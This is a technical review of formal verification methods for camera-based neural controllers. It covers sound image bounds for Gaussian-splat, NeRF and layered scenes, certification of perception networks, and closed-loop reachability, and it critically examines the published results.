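The inverse of X₀ is a fixed matrix, so the series consists only of additions and multiplications. The remainder still contains a division, but it shrinks as more terms are added, and AbstractSplat uses k = 8 by default. If ‖Δ‖ reaches 1 somewhere in the range, the tool splits the range until ‖Δ‖ stays below 1 in every part. AbstractSplat also postpones the division by depth. It multiplies the projected quantities by powers of Z that later cancel in the exponent, so the only division left is in the inverse.

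Li and colleagues test the series on a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries vary within these ranges:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.60 to 0.90 | −0.2 to 0.02 |
| Second row | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.90 to 1.30 |

The width of the result is the norm of the difference between its upper and lower bounds. The adjugate method gives 1.22, the series 0.70 and random sampling 0.66. The entry −0.2 must be a misprint for −0.02, which gives an exact width of 0.66 and so matches the sampling. With −0.2, the exact width would be 0.79, and no sound method could produce a width as small as 0.70.

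The series does not help much with long, thin blobs, whose covariance matrices are nearly singular. One example blob in the March paper is about seven times as long as it is wide. Its covariance entries vary by about 1% or less, but one entry of the inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9. The resulting opacity bounds are so loose that they spoil the image. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which made the bounds much tighter. Retraining changes the scene model to suit the analysis, however, and may make it match the photographs less well.

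### Replacing the sort by depth

Ji and colleagues use the two white blobs, with opacities 0.8 and 0.5, to illustrate the problem with sorting. Suppose the first is between 9 and 11 m away and the second is always exactly 1 m farther, so between 10 and 12 m. Because these ranges overlap, a verifier that considers each depth separately has to allow either blob to be in front. It can then only bound the front and rear opacities between 0.5 and 0.8 each, and the fraction of light that passes through the front blob between 0.2 and 0.5. The resulting bounds on brightness are 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, although the true brightness is always 0.9.

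Both tools avoid sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs. Let Ind(z) be 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let dᵢ be the depth of blob i. The blending formula becomes

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ (1 − αⱼ · Ind(dᵢ − dⱼ)).

Πⱼ means the product over all blobs j. A blob in front of i contributes the factor 1 − αⱼ, and any other blob contributes 1. In the example, the difference between the depths is always 1 m, so the comparison always gives the same result and the bounds shrink to exactly 0.9.

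In another test, a red, a green and a blue blob are in view, and each coordinate varies by up to 0.3 in either direction. At one pixel, the upper bound on the red value is 0.6526 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparisons. The largest value found by sampling is 0.574.

The pairwise form is ideal for a camera that moves without turning, because this changes every depth by the same amount and the order of the blobs never changes, as with AirVerif's triangles. If the camera turns, two blobs can swap places, and the pairwise form can then be worse than sorting. With the two white blobs, bounding each blob's contribution separately allows both to be in front at once, or both behind. The bounds on the brightness then run from 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, even though the brightness is 0.9 in either order. Splitting the poses leaves fewer pairs undecided, but it does not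 tighten the bounds for a pair that still swaps within a part.

Swapping two blobs of different colours also changes the real image abruptly, by α₁α₂(c₁ − c₂), and a tight bound has to include this jump. For example, swapping a white blob and a black blob with opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 changes the pixel's brightness by 0.4.

The two blending formulas agree only if no two blobs have exactly the same depth. When two blobs tie, both comparisons return 0, so neither blob dims the other, and the white blobs add up to 1.3 instead of 0.9. Exact ties are very unlikely in a trained scene, but they could occur in one built by hand, such as a flat wall of blobs facing the camera. Breaking ties by the blobs' numbering would fix this.

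### Nesting the products along a ray

The points on a NeRF ray have a fixed order, so they need no sorting. However, the opacity of the first point appears in the contribution of every point behind it. If a verifier bounds these contributions separately and adds the bounds, it may use a high value of that opacity in one term and a low value in another.

AbstractRender rewrites the sum so that each opacity appears in only one step. It starts with black at the far end of the ray and works towards the camera, replacing the colour at each point by

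new colour = αᵢ cᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) × old colour.

In an example with five points, the opacities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 from front to back, and each can vary by 0.1 in either direction. Taking the smallest and largest result at each step gives:

| Point, from the back | Its brightness | Its opacity | Brightness of this point and all behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
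| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.73 to 0.849 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.838 to 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.827 to 0.926 |

The last row gives the exact range if the opacities vary independently, and AbstractRender reports the same bounds up to rounding. The original formula gives 0.780 to 1.029, which includes values brighter than any point on the ray. Ten thousand random samples covered 0.831 to 0.922.

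The nested form takes longer because its steps must run one after another. For splats, it also requires the order of the blobs to be fixed.

### What the theorem covers

The soundness theorem for AbstractSplat applies to any set of scenes and cameras described by linear constraints. The set of colours computed for each pixel contains every colour the renderer would produce there from any of those scenes and cameras.

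The proof goes through the program line by line. For any scene and camera in the set, the first line computes a value that lies within that line's bounds, because the bounds hold for every input in the set. The next line takes this value as input, and its bounds hold for everything the previous bounds allow, so its result also lies within bounds. The same reasoning applies to each line up to the final colour. It covers the Taylor series because the series and its remainder enclose the true inverse, and it covers the pairwise blending because that gives the same colour as sorting.

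This proves that the bounds are correct but not that they are tight enough to be useful. The theorem in the NeurIPS paper states that piecewise linear functions can enclose every operation in both rewritten renderers as closely as desired, so splitting the poses finely enough gives tight bounds. Because the comparison Ind jumps from 0 to 1, this is true only if the splits follow the poses at which two blobs have equal depth. With hundreds of thousands of blobs, no practical partition can do that for every pair.

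The renderer in these theorems is simpler than the ones people normally use. In most splat scenes, a blob's colour depends on the viewing direction, which lets the scene reproduce reflections, but Ji and colleagues give each blob a single RGB colour. The usual formula for direction-dependent colour is continuous, so the same kind of bounds could cover it, though they would be looser. The theorems also do not cover the shortcuts that fast splat renderers take, such as skipping blobs that are almost invisible at a pixel.

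For NeRFs, the theorem assumes a fixed number of evenly spaced points on each ray. Many NeRF programs instead sample a ray coarsely first and then add points where a surface is likely. With fixed points 10 cm apart, a ray can pass through a thin cable without sampling it. The proof still holds, but for images that lack the cable at that pixel.

The proofs also use exact real numbers, whereas a graphics processor rounds every result. How closely the reconstructed scene resembles the real place is a separate question. *QuantileGS* (2026) approaches it with statistical bounds on the colour errors of splat images.

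### How tight the images are

Li and colleagues tested AbstractSplat on six scenes with about 57,000 to 878,000 blobs. A pixel's gap is the distance in RGB space between its upper and lower bounds, √(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²). Each colour value lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most √3, or about 1.73. If an image's largest gap is 1.73, the bounds on at least one pixel allow any colour. The mean gap over all pixels measures how loose the bounds are overall. If the three colour values are equally uncertain, a gap of 0.47 means that the bounds on each are about 0.27 apart.

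The table shows eight of the thirteen tests. "Parts" is the number of pieces the researchers split the poses into. They computed bounds for each piece separately, then combined the results into one image. The sampled gap comes from rendering random poses in the range.

| Scene | Blobs | Pixels | Change of pose | Parts | Time | Mean gap, bounds | Mean gap, sampled | Largest gap, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
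| Pine trees | 113,368 | 72 × 72 | 2 m along one axis | 10 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 72 × 72 | 10 m along one axis | 100 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 72 × 72 | 10 m along one axis | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 80 × 80 | 0.3 rad turn | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| Street | 144,336 | 48 × 48 | 1 cm and 0.001 rad, all axes | 1 | 2.4 min | 0.69 | 0.04 | 1.73 |
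| Garden | 524,407 | 100 × 100 | 5 cm along one axis | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 200 × 200 | 2 mm, all axes | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.53 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 160 × 160 | 0.001 rad turn | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.64 |

In every test, the bounds contained all the sampled colours, as the theorem requires. But in ten of the thirteen tests, including three with the bulldozer and one with the street that the table leaves out, at least one pixel was unbounded. A large maximum gap is partly unavoidable because some pixels change a lot, for example where the edge of the bulldozer moves across them. The mean gaps are more worrying. For the airport, the bounds are 20 times as wide as the sampled range, although a turn of 0.001 radians would shift the image by only about 0.14 pixels if the field of view is 60 degrees. For the garden, the bounds cover almost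 two thirds of the largest possible gap, so they contain little information about the image.

Li and colleagues attribute the looseness of the bounds mainly to the repeated multiplications in the pairwise blending formula. Splitting the poses into more parts tightens the bounds, but slowly. For the pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and took 34 minutes longer. The sampled gap was 0.18, so this removed about a fifth of the excess.

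For a proof, a verifier can pass the image for each part through the network separately. These images have tighter bounds than a single combined image. To certify an image classifier for a camera circling an aeroplane, Ji and colleagues split the circle into 62,832 parts of 0.0001 radians each.

Most of AbstractSplat's computation is comparing pairs of blobs. The pine tree scene has about 13 billion ordered pairs, so the tool divides the image into small square tiles and processes the blobs in batches. Larger tiles and larger batches both reduced the running time but used more memory. On a 48 by 48 image of this scene, tiles of 4 by 4 pixels took 283 seconds and 2.2 GB of graphics memory, while tiles of 8 by 8 took 110 seconds and 15 GB. With 8 by 8 tiles, increasing the batch size from 2,000 to 30,000 blobs cut the time from 256 to 91 seconds and raised memory use from about 10 to 21 GB.

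### Comparison with interval images of meshes

Two of the scenes, the pine trees and the street, come from the tests of CamVerif. Li and colleagues rendered images of the meshes, trained splat scenes on those images, and compared the two methods at 49 by 49 pixels. The table shows four of the eight direct comparisons.

| Scene | Change of position | Time, splats | Time, mesh | Mean gap, splats | Mean gap, mesh | Largest gap, splats | Largest gap, mesh |
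|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 1 cm | 125 s | 222 s | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Pine trees | 2 cm | 124 s | 251 s | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Street | 1 cm | 105 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| Street | 3 cm | 111 s | 29 min | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1.54 | 1.65 |

AbstractSplat was faster in all eight comparisons. The paper reports a speed-up of 2 to 14 times, but the individual speed-ups range from 1.3 times for one view of the pine trees to almost 17 times for one view of the street. According to the abstract, the method also preserves precision. This is true of the maximum gap, which was smaller for AbstractSplat in seven comparisons, but the mean gap was smaller for the mesh method in seven and equal in the other.

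In a mesh, even a tiny movement can leave the colour of a pixel at a triangle's edge completely undetermined, but most other pixels keep exactly one colour, so the mean gap hardly grows with the range of poses. A blob fades gradually, so its largest gap shrinks with the range. However, several blobs contribute to almost every pixel, and the looseness from all of them adds up across the image.

Li and colleagues suggest using the extra speed to split the range of poses further. For the street, this would soon make the method slower than the mesh method. The camera can move along three axes, so cutting a 3 cm range along each axis into 1 cm ranges makes 27 parts. At 105 seconds each, they would take 47 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for the mesh method.

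Camera rotation, which only AbstractSplat can handle, loosens the bounds in the street scene. A rotation of 0.001 radians about one axis gave a mean gap of 0.51, almost five times the gap for a 1 cm shift along all three axes.

### The claim of 3% error

The abstract of the NeurIPS paper puts the over-approximation error at "up to 3%" compared with sampling. The *Abstract Rendering* project page strengthens this to "no more than 3%". The tables do not support 3% as an upper limit. Here are the mean gaps for the nine tests with a moving camera:

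| Scene | Change of pose | Splats | NeRF | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 rad | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Chair | 0.1 rad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drums | 0.1 m | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Pine trees | 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 10 m | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 0.027 rad | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Airport | 0.03 rad | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
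| Aeroplane | 2 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

For the chair, the drums and the garden, the NeRF gap exceeds the sampled gap by 0.03 or less. The 3% figure fits these three cases if it means 0.03 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, but none of the splat results comes that close, so "as little as 3%" would describe the results better. In the worst case, the airport, the excess is 0.37, or 21% of the largest possible gap. For the pine trees with a 2 m range, the splat bounds are 4.5 times as wide as the sampled range.

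Sampling may miss extreme colours, so the true excess may be somewhat smaller than these differences. But Ji and colleagues rendered 50 images for each of hundreds or thousands of parts, so the sampled ranges should be fairly accurate. A bigger problem is that the table has only one sampled value for each test, although the splat and NeRF versions of an object are different scenes. For the bulldozer and the pine trees, that value equals the one in the March paper, which dealt only with splats. The near-perfect NeRF results may therefore come from comparing bounds for the NeRF scene with samples from the splat scene.

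The NeRF bounds are tighter than the splat bounds in all nine tests. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the nested form of the blending sum, which they do not use for splats because a turning camera can change the depth order. But in five of the nine tests the camera moves without turning, so the depth order is fixed and the nested form should work for splats too. Using it in those tests might tighten the splat bounds considerably.

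### Letting the scene vary

The same method can bound images of a scene that is only partly known, because the positions, colours and opacities of the blobs are inputs to the renderer, like the pose. In one test, Li and colleagues kept the camera still and let two roadside trees move by up to 1 m. In others, they varied the amount of red in the trees or their opacity. A proof that uses the image bounds from the first test covers every position of the trees within that range. This relaxes the assumption that nothing in the scene moves, but the trees must still be in the scene model.

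AbstractRender also bounds the images produced when the hue or colour saturation of a whole NeRF scene varies. These bounds can be very tight. For the drums, a hue change of 0.2 gave a mean gap of 0.63, compared with 0.62 from sampling. The bounds were looser when the opacity of the trees varied by 0.2, with a mean gap of 0.59 compared with 0.27 from sampling, because the opacities go through all the multiplications in the blending formula. A uniform change of hue is only a rough model of different lighting. A reconstructed scene stores shadows as part of the colours of the ground and walls, so changing the hue does not move them as a change in the sun's position would.

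## From image bounds to control actions and future states

An abstract image bounds the images the camera can record from a set of poses. The verifier must then determine which actions the network can output for those images and where those actions can take the vehicle. Both calculations can lose information, and in a closed loop each loss enlarges the set of states from which the next time step starts.

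### What separate pixel bounds lose

Suppose a camera views a white line, one pixel wide, on a dark background. As the camera moves, the line shifts s pixels from one column toward the next, where s is between 0 and 1. If each pixel averages the light over its area, the pixel in the new column has brightness s and the one in the old column has brightness 1 − s, so the two always add up to 1. An interval image bounds each value separately between 0 and 1, which allows their sum to be anything from 0 to 2. It therefore includes pictures in which the line has vanished and pictures in which it is two pixels wide.

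Bounds written as linear functions of the pose preserve the relation between pixel values. If these functions are s for one pixel and 1 − s for the other, where s describes the pose, the terms in s cancel when a neuron adds them. Even if each pixel value can differ from its function by up to 0.05, the sum stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

How much precision interval bounds lose depends on the network's weights. A neuron that subtracts one pixel from the other has a true range of −1 to 1, and interval bounds give exactly that range. For a neuron that adds them, the interval's whole width is error, because interval bounds add up the uncertainty of every input even when the changes cancel. In a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, a neuron in the first layer may read 30,000 values. If each value has an interval 0.1 wide and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, the neuron's interval is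 30 wide. The true range may be tiny, because one small camera movement determines all 30,000 changes.

Linear bounds stop helping when pixel values jump. Suppose the renderer has no intermediate shades, so the line switches columns at s = 0.5. Any straight line that bounds either pixel's value from above must be at least 1 at the jump, so the upper bound on the sum is at least 2 there. By the same argument, the lower bound is at most 0. The verifier has to split the range at the jump to do better than intervals. Linear bounds therefore suit scene models with gradual transitions, such as splats, better than meshes with hard edges.

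### Certifying classifiers, pose estimators and detectors

*Abstract Rendering* passes its abstract images to three perception networks and uses CROWN to bound their outputs. The first network is a ResNet image classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The camera circles an object at a fixed distance and height, always facing it. *Abstract Rendering* splits the circle into small parts and computes an abstract image for each. It certifies every angle in a part if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

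| Object | Scene | Parts | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Car | Splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Truck | Splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Aeroplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 h |

Apart from sampling errors, no verifier could certify more than the sampled share. Relative to that limit, the method did worst on the truck, where it certified fewer than half of the parts that looked correct in sampling. The figure for the NeRF aeroplane is low mostly because the classifier was right in only a quarter of the parts. The camera flew 36 m above the aeroplane in that scene, compared with 10 m in the splat scene, which may have made the aeroplane harder to recognise. Side views of the aeroplane and the car were easiest to certify, as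 was the front left of the truck.

Ji and colleagues analysed a full 360-degree sweep and describe their guarantees as covering it, but the analysis left between 23% and 77% of each circle without a certificate. The circle is also a very thin set of poses. At a distance of 40 m, each of its 62,832 parts is about 4 mm long. Covering a band of circles 1 m high in steps of 4 mm would take 250 such runs, or about 200 days for the aeroplane.

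The certification test, as the paper words it, also ignores how the class scores vary together. If the correct class scores 5 + s and a rival scores 4 + s, with s between −1 and 1, the correct class always wins by 1. But the test bounds each score separately, giving ranges of 4 to 6 and 3 to 5, and it fails because these overlap. Bounding the difference between the two scores avoids this.

Of the other two networks, one estimates a pose and the other detects an object, both while the camera moves along a line. GateNet, designed to find the gates in drone races, estimates the camera's position relative to the object after extra training on the aeroplane and the truck. YOLO draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score.

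| Network | Object | Scene | Camera movement | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateNet | Aeroplane | Splats | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 h |
| GateNet | Truck | Splats | 1 m | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 h |
| GateNet | Aeroplane | NeRF | 20 m | 46.7% | 37.2% | 1.4 h |
| GateNet | Truck | NeRF | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |
| YOLO | Aeroplane | Splats | 6 m | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7.0 h |
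| YOLO | Truck | Splats | 1 m | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6.1 h |
| YOLO | Aeroplane | NeRF | 3.5 m | 92.2% | 80.4% | 2.0 h |
| YOLO | Truck | NeRF | 1.5 m | 100.0% | 71.0% | 1.1 h |

GateNet passes if its position error stays below 20% of the true value. The paper does not define this further, but the tolerance is probably relative to something smaller than the distance to the object. A tolerance of 20% of that distance would allow an error of 35 m for the splat aeroplane, which is 174 m away, and a fixed guess at the middle of the 6 m range would pass everywhere. YOLO passes if at least one box keeps a confidence above a threshold, which is about 0.45 in the splat scenes but only 0.12 in the NeRF scenes. The stated test does not require the box to be around the object.

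None of these networks is a controller, and Ji and colleagues leave the certification of visual control to future work. A closed-loop proof needs a bound at every pose the vehicle can reach, so covering 70% of poses is not enough unless the vehicle provably avoids the other 30%.

### Certificates from random sampling

In 2022, Hu and colleagues proposed a statistical alternative called camera-motion smoothing. It applies randomised smoothing, a general technique for making classifiers robust, to the camera's pose. The resulting system classifies images from many random poses around the actual one and returns the most frequent class. When the camera moves a little, the old and new distributions of poses overlap heavily, so the frequency of each class cannot change much.

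For movement along one axis, suppose the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least P > 0.5. Then the result cannot change for any camera shift smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 cm and P = 0.9, the certified distance is about 1.28 cm.

Smoothing estimates a lower bound on P from samples because P can't be computed exactly. Its certificate therefore holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. That is enough for one image, but the chance of an error grows in a closed loop. If a proof relies on 100 certificates at 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. A certificate from bound propagation has no such failure probability, and it applies to the original network, whereas smoothing certifies the voting version.

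Smoothing only requires running the network, so it works for networks far too large for bound propagation. Ji and colleagues write that camera-motion smoothing gave the first certificates for small movements in all six pose coordinates, but that it needs a dense point cloud of the scene and covers only narrow ranges. A later version by Hu and colleagues divides up the poses and smooths the images directly. It is more efficient, but Ji and colleagues consider it still conservative and limited to modest movements.

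### A scene made of moving layers

Estornell and colleagues close the loop. Their method treats the scene as a stack of flat pictures, one for each moving object, on a fixed background. Each picture has a mask, which is 1 where the object covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The pictures and masks need to be prepared only once per scene and work with any controller.

The state determines how each picture moves. Their main example is Acrobot, a standard control task with two linked arms, in which a motor at the joint between the arms has to swing the free end upwards. The state consists of the two arm angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and their rates of change, but only the angles affect the image. The first arm's picture rotates by θ₁ about the fixed pivot. The second arm's picture rotates by θ₂ and then shifts by

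(r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁),

where r is the length of the first arm in pixels. This shift puts it at the end of the first arm. (The formula assumes that θ₂ is measured from a fixed direction. The usual version of Acrobot measures it from the first arm, and the second picture would then have to rotate by θ₁ + θ₂.)

To draw a moved picture, the program works backwards from each pixel of the new image to the point of the original picture that lands there. That point usually lies between pixel centres, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. A point 30% of the way from a black pixel to a white one gets the value 0.3. Pixel values therefore change gradually with the state, as linear bounds require.

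The program then blends the layers. Let Aᵢ and Yᵢ be the values of layer i's moved mask and moved picture at some pixel, and let Y₀ be the background there. The pixel's value is

Compositing the layers over the background gives a pixel value of Y₀ × (product of 1 − Aᵢ over all layers) + Σᵢ Aᵢ Yᵢ × (product of 1 − Aⱼ over all layers j in front of i), where Y₀ is the background value and Aᵢ and Yᵢ are the opacity and value of layer i.

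For example, take a white background (Y₀ = 1), a first arm with A₁ = 0.5 and Y₁ = 0.6, and a second arm in front of it with A₂ = 0.25 and Y₂ = 0.2. The background contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, the first arm 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the second 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, for a total of 0.65. The formula resembles the one used to blend Gaussian splats, but it has only a few layers and their order never changes.

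### Bounding the layers and the next state

For a set of states, the verifier first finds the range of each rotation and shift, then bounds every pixel of every moved picture and mask. Applying CROWN directly to the rotation and averaging can take too much memory and give useless bounds, so Estornell and colleagues use DeepG. Balunović and colleagues published this tool in 2019 to certify image classifiers against rotations and similar changes.

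DeepG looks for the best pair of straight lines to bound each pixel's value from below and above. For each line, it samples some values of the movement parameter, fits the line to the resulting pixel values, bounds the line's largest possible error over the whole range, and shifts the line by that amount to make it a valid bound. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness is μ² for a movement μ between 0 and 1, and the samples are μ = 0, 0.4 and 1. The line μ − 0.24 lies on or below all three sampled values, but at μ = 0.5 it gives 0.26, while the true brightness is 0.25. This is its worst error, so lowering the line by 0.01 to μ − 0.25 makes it a valid lower bound everywhere in the range.

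A modified version of CROWN starts from DeepG's lines and bounds the products in the blending formula, which gives a lower and an upper linear function for each pixel of the complete image. CROWN propagates these functions through the controller to obtain a range of actions. The dynamics then map the ranges of states and actions to a box that contains every possible next state, because each stage encloses all possible values. This sound over-approximation is the starting set for the next step. If the controller also reads quantities that a still image cannot show, such as the arms' speeds, the method treats them as extra pixels.

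The published algorithm still loses some relations between the layers because it gives each movement parameter its own lower and upper limit. Suppose θ₁ is between 45 and 50 degrees and the first arm is 30 pixels long. The joint is then between 19.3 and 21.2 pixels from the pivot horizontally, and between 21.2 and 23.0 vertically. Within these separate limits, the end of the first arm and the start of the second can be up to 2.6 pixels apart, so the abstract image includes images in which the arms are disconnected. Expressing both layers' bounds in terms of θ₁ would exclude many of these images.

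### CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from Gym, a widely used collection of simulated control problems. Besides Acrobot, these are Pendulum, a single swinging arm, and CartPole, a cart that balances a pole. The controllers are fully connected networks with six layers, trained by reinforcement learning on colour images. The time for bounding the image once, in seconds, was:

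| Image size in pixels | Acrobot | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 25 × 25 | 4.92 | 4.83 | 0.36 |
| 50 × 50 | 6.03 | 5.96 | 1.13 |
| 100 × 100 | 26.20 | 17.28 | 4.32 |

Computing bounds for an image of 100 by 100 pixels took only 7 to 36 times as long as for one of 10 by 10, though it has 100 times as many pixels. These times exclude the controller and the dynamics, and they grow with the range of states because DeepG has to search a larger range for errors. At 26.2 seconds per image, 20 steps of Acrobot would take almost nine minutes. Dividing the range of each of the four state variables into ten would make 10,000 starting boxes, and computing 20 steps from every box would take two months on one machine.

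The boxes remained useful for several time steps and contained the simulated states, as they must. Estornell and colleagues measure how loose the boxes are by adding the distances from each side to the nearest simulated state across all state variables. This slack grew with the number of steps in every task, and fastest for the Acrobot controller with 100 by 100 images, where the second arm's angle was the hardest to bound. The measure is useful for following one system over time, but it adds angles to speeds, so totals for different tasks are not comparable.

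Bounds were generally looser at higher resolutions. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each resolution also had its own controller, and a controller trained on larger images may react more erratically. Testing one controller on images of different sizes, with a fixed step that scales them to its input size, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiments demonstrate the method but do not prove that any of these controllers is safe, because they compare the boxes with simulations and do not check them against an unsafe set. The image map is also only as accurate as its layers. For example, Gym redraws an arm as a polygon at each angle, so its pixels can differ slightly from those of a rotated picture of the arm. Estornell and colleagues say the method suits training in simulation, where the state is available and the scene divides into objects, and that real scenes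 would need further guarantees.

### How the error grows from step to step

The box for the next state is too large partly because the dynamics receive the states and the actions as separate ranges. For example, if a vehicle is at a sideways distance x from its path and its controller always moves it halfway back, then u = −0.5x and the next position is x + u = 0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next position lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But a verifier that uses only the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, must include the impossible pair x = 1 and u = 0.5, and obtains −1.5 to 1.5. This range allows the error to grow by half, although the controller halves it at every step.

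The bounds on the image add their own slack. For a smooth image map, the gap between the linear bounds grows roughly with the square of the range they cover, because that is how far a curve departs from a straight line. Let w be half the width of the range of x, and suppose that the image and the network together make the action uncertain by an extra w² in each direction. A verifier that keeps the relation between state and action then gets

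w(t+1) = 0.5 w(t) + w(t)²,

while one that treats them separately gets

w(t+1) = 1.5 w(t) + w(t)².

| Step | Relation kept, start at 0.4 | Relation kept, start at 0.6 | Separate ranges, start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.74 | 2.24 |

The true range halves at every step in all three cases. If the analysis keeps the relation, the bounds shrink when w starts below 0.5 and diverge when it starts above, so a slightly smaller starting set can make a failing analysis succeed. If the analysis uses separate ranges, the bounds diverge from any starting width, and splitting the starting set into smaller pieces only delays this.

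Limits on brightness and steering keep the computed bounds from growing indefinitely. If most pixels in the abstract image can take any value from 0 to 1, the network could be receiving almost any picture. If the range of actions reaches the steering limits on both sides, the image no longer restricts the action, as happened with CamVerif in the London street. Checking both ranges during a run shows early whether it is worth continuing.

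### Splitting the states

Halving a box along each of its n state variables makes 2ⁿ smaller boxes, which is 4 for two variables, 16 for Acrobot or CartPole, and 64 for a full camera pose. After three rounds of halving, one full-pose box becomes 64³, or 262,144, boxes, each with its own sequence of abstract images.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* tries to split a box of starting states only where splitting helps. Its camera is a learned image generator, but the splitting rule would work with a geometric camera too. The method distinguishes two kinds of undecided box. A mixed box contains both starting states that satisfy the property and ones that violate it, so no bounds can settle it as a whole. The method uses simulations to predict where the boundary between the two lies, and splits the box there. A loose box contains only one kind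 of starting state, but its bounds are too wide to show this. For a loose box, the method runs a few simulations to find the state variable for which the two halves of its range lead to the most different actions, and splits the box only along that variable.

Halving the variable with the widest range is a natural choice for a controller that reads the state directly. It suits a camera-based controller less well, because a variable with a narrow range may change the image much more than one with a wide range. On CartPole, with a fixed limit on computing time, splitting every variable left 21.88% of the starting set undecided, while the action-guided rule left 8.18%. The action-guided rule was the only one tested that decided at least 90% of the set within that limit.

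The generator turns a few state variables into an image of thousands of pixels, which the controller takes as input. A standard backward pass through this computation would bound each pixel separately. The researchers avoid this by carrying linear bounds forwards from the state to the image and working backwards only for the final result. But they too combine a box of states with a separate range of actions after each step.

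### Bounding several steps together

Cai and colleagues avoid the separation with a technique they call composition, which includes the dynamics in the network computation so that it outputs the next state instead of the action. In a second technique, unrolling, they join several copies of the whole loop into one large network. The verifier then bounds the state after two or three steps directly from the starting state, without first enclosing the intermediate states in boxes. They tested both techniques with a learned generator, but the techniques also apply to a geometric camera.

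On the taxiing aircraft of Katz and colleagues, they divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. From one starting cell, the old method allowed 18 cells after one step, and composition reduced this to 13. Unrolling made a bigger difference over longer periods:

| Method | Cells after two steps | Cells after the set stops changing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 55 | 661 |
| Composition, one step at a time | 40 | 383 |
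| Composition, two steps together | 25 | 240 |

Composition can fail if the dynamics contain functions that are hard to bound. The aircraft's heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle, and the tangent goes to infinity at 90 degrees. The first rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, so the verifier α,β-CROWN returned an infinite range. Cai and colleagues had to switch to a method that tracks the ReLU network exactly and approximates the dynamics around each set of states. This method is feasible only for networks of moderate size.

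The second system is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary car. Each time step is 0.05 seconds, and a grid of 100 by 100 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. Simulation found unsafe trajectories from 3,463 cells. Of the other 6,537, bounding one step at a time proved none safe, bounding two steps together proved 384 safe, and bounding three together proved 2,669 safe.

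The one-step version fails because it rounds the reachable set to the grid. In the lowest row of cells, the car moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second, or 1.5 cm per step, but each cell is 60 cm long. As soon as part of the reachable set touches the next cell, the method must count that whole cell as reachable. The computed reachable set can therefore advance 60 cm per step and cover the whole 60 m in about five seconds, even though the car is nearly stationary.

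Longer steps reduce this problem. Cai and colleagues found that a slower controller was easier to verify but slightly less safe. When they analyzed three steps together, lowering the control rate from 20 to 5 times per second cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5% but raised the number of unsafe cells in simulation by 4.4%.

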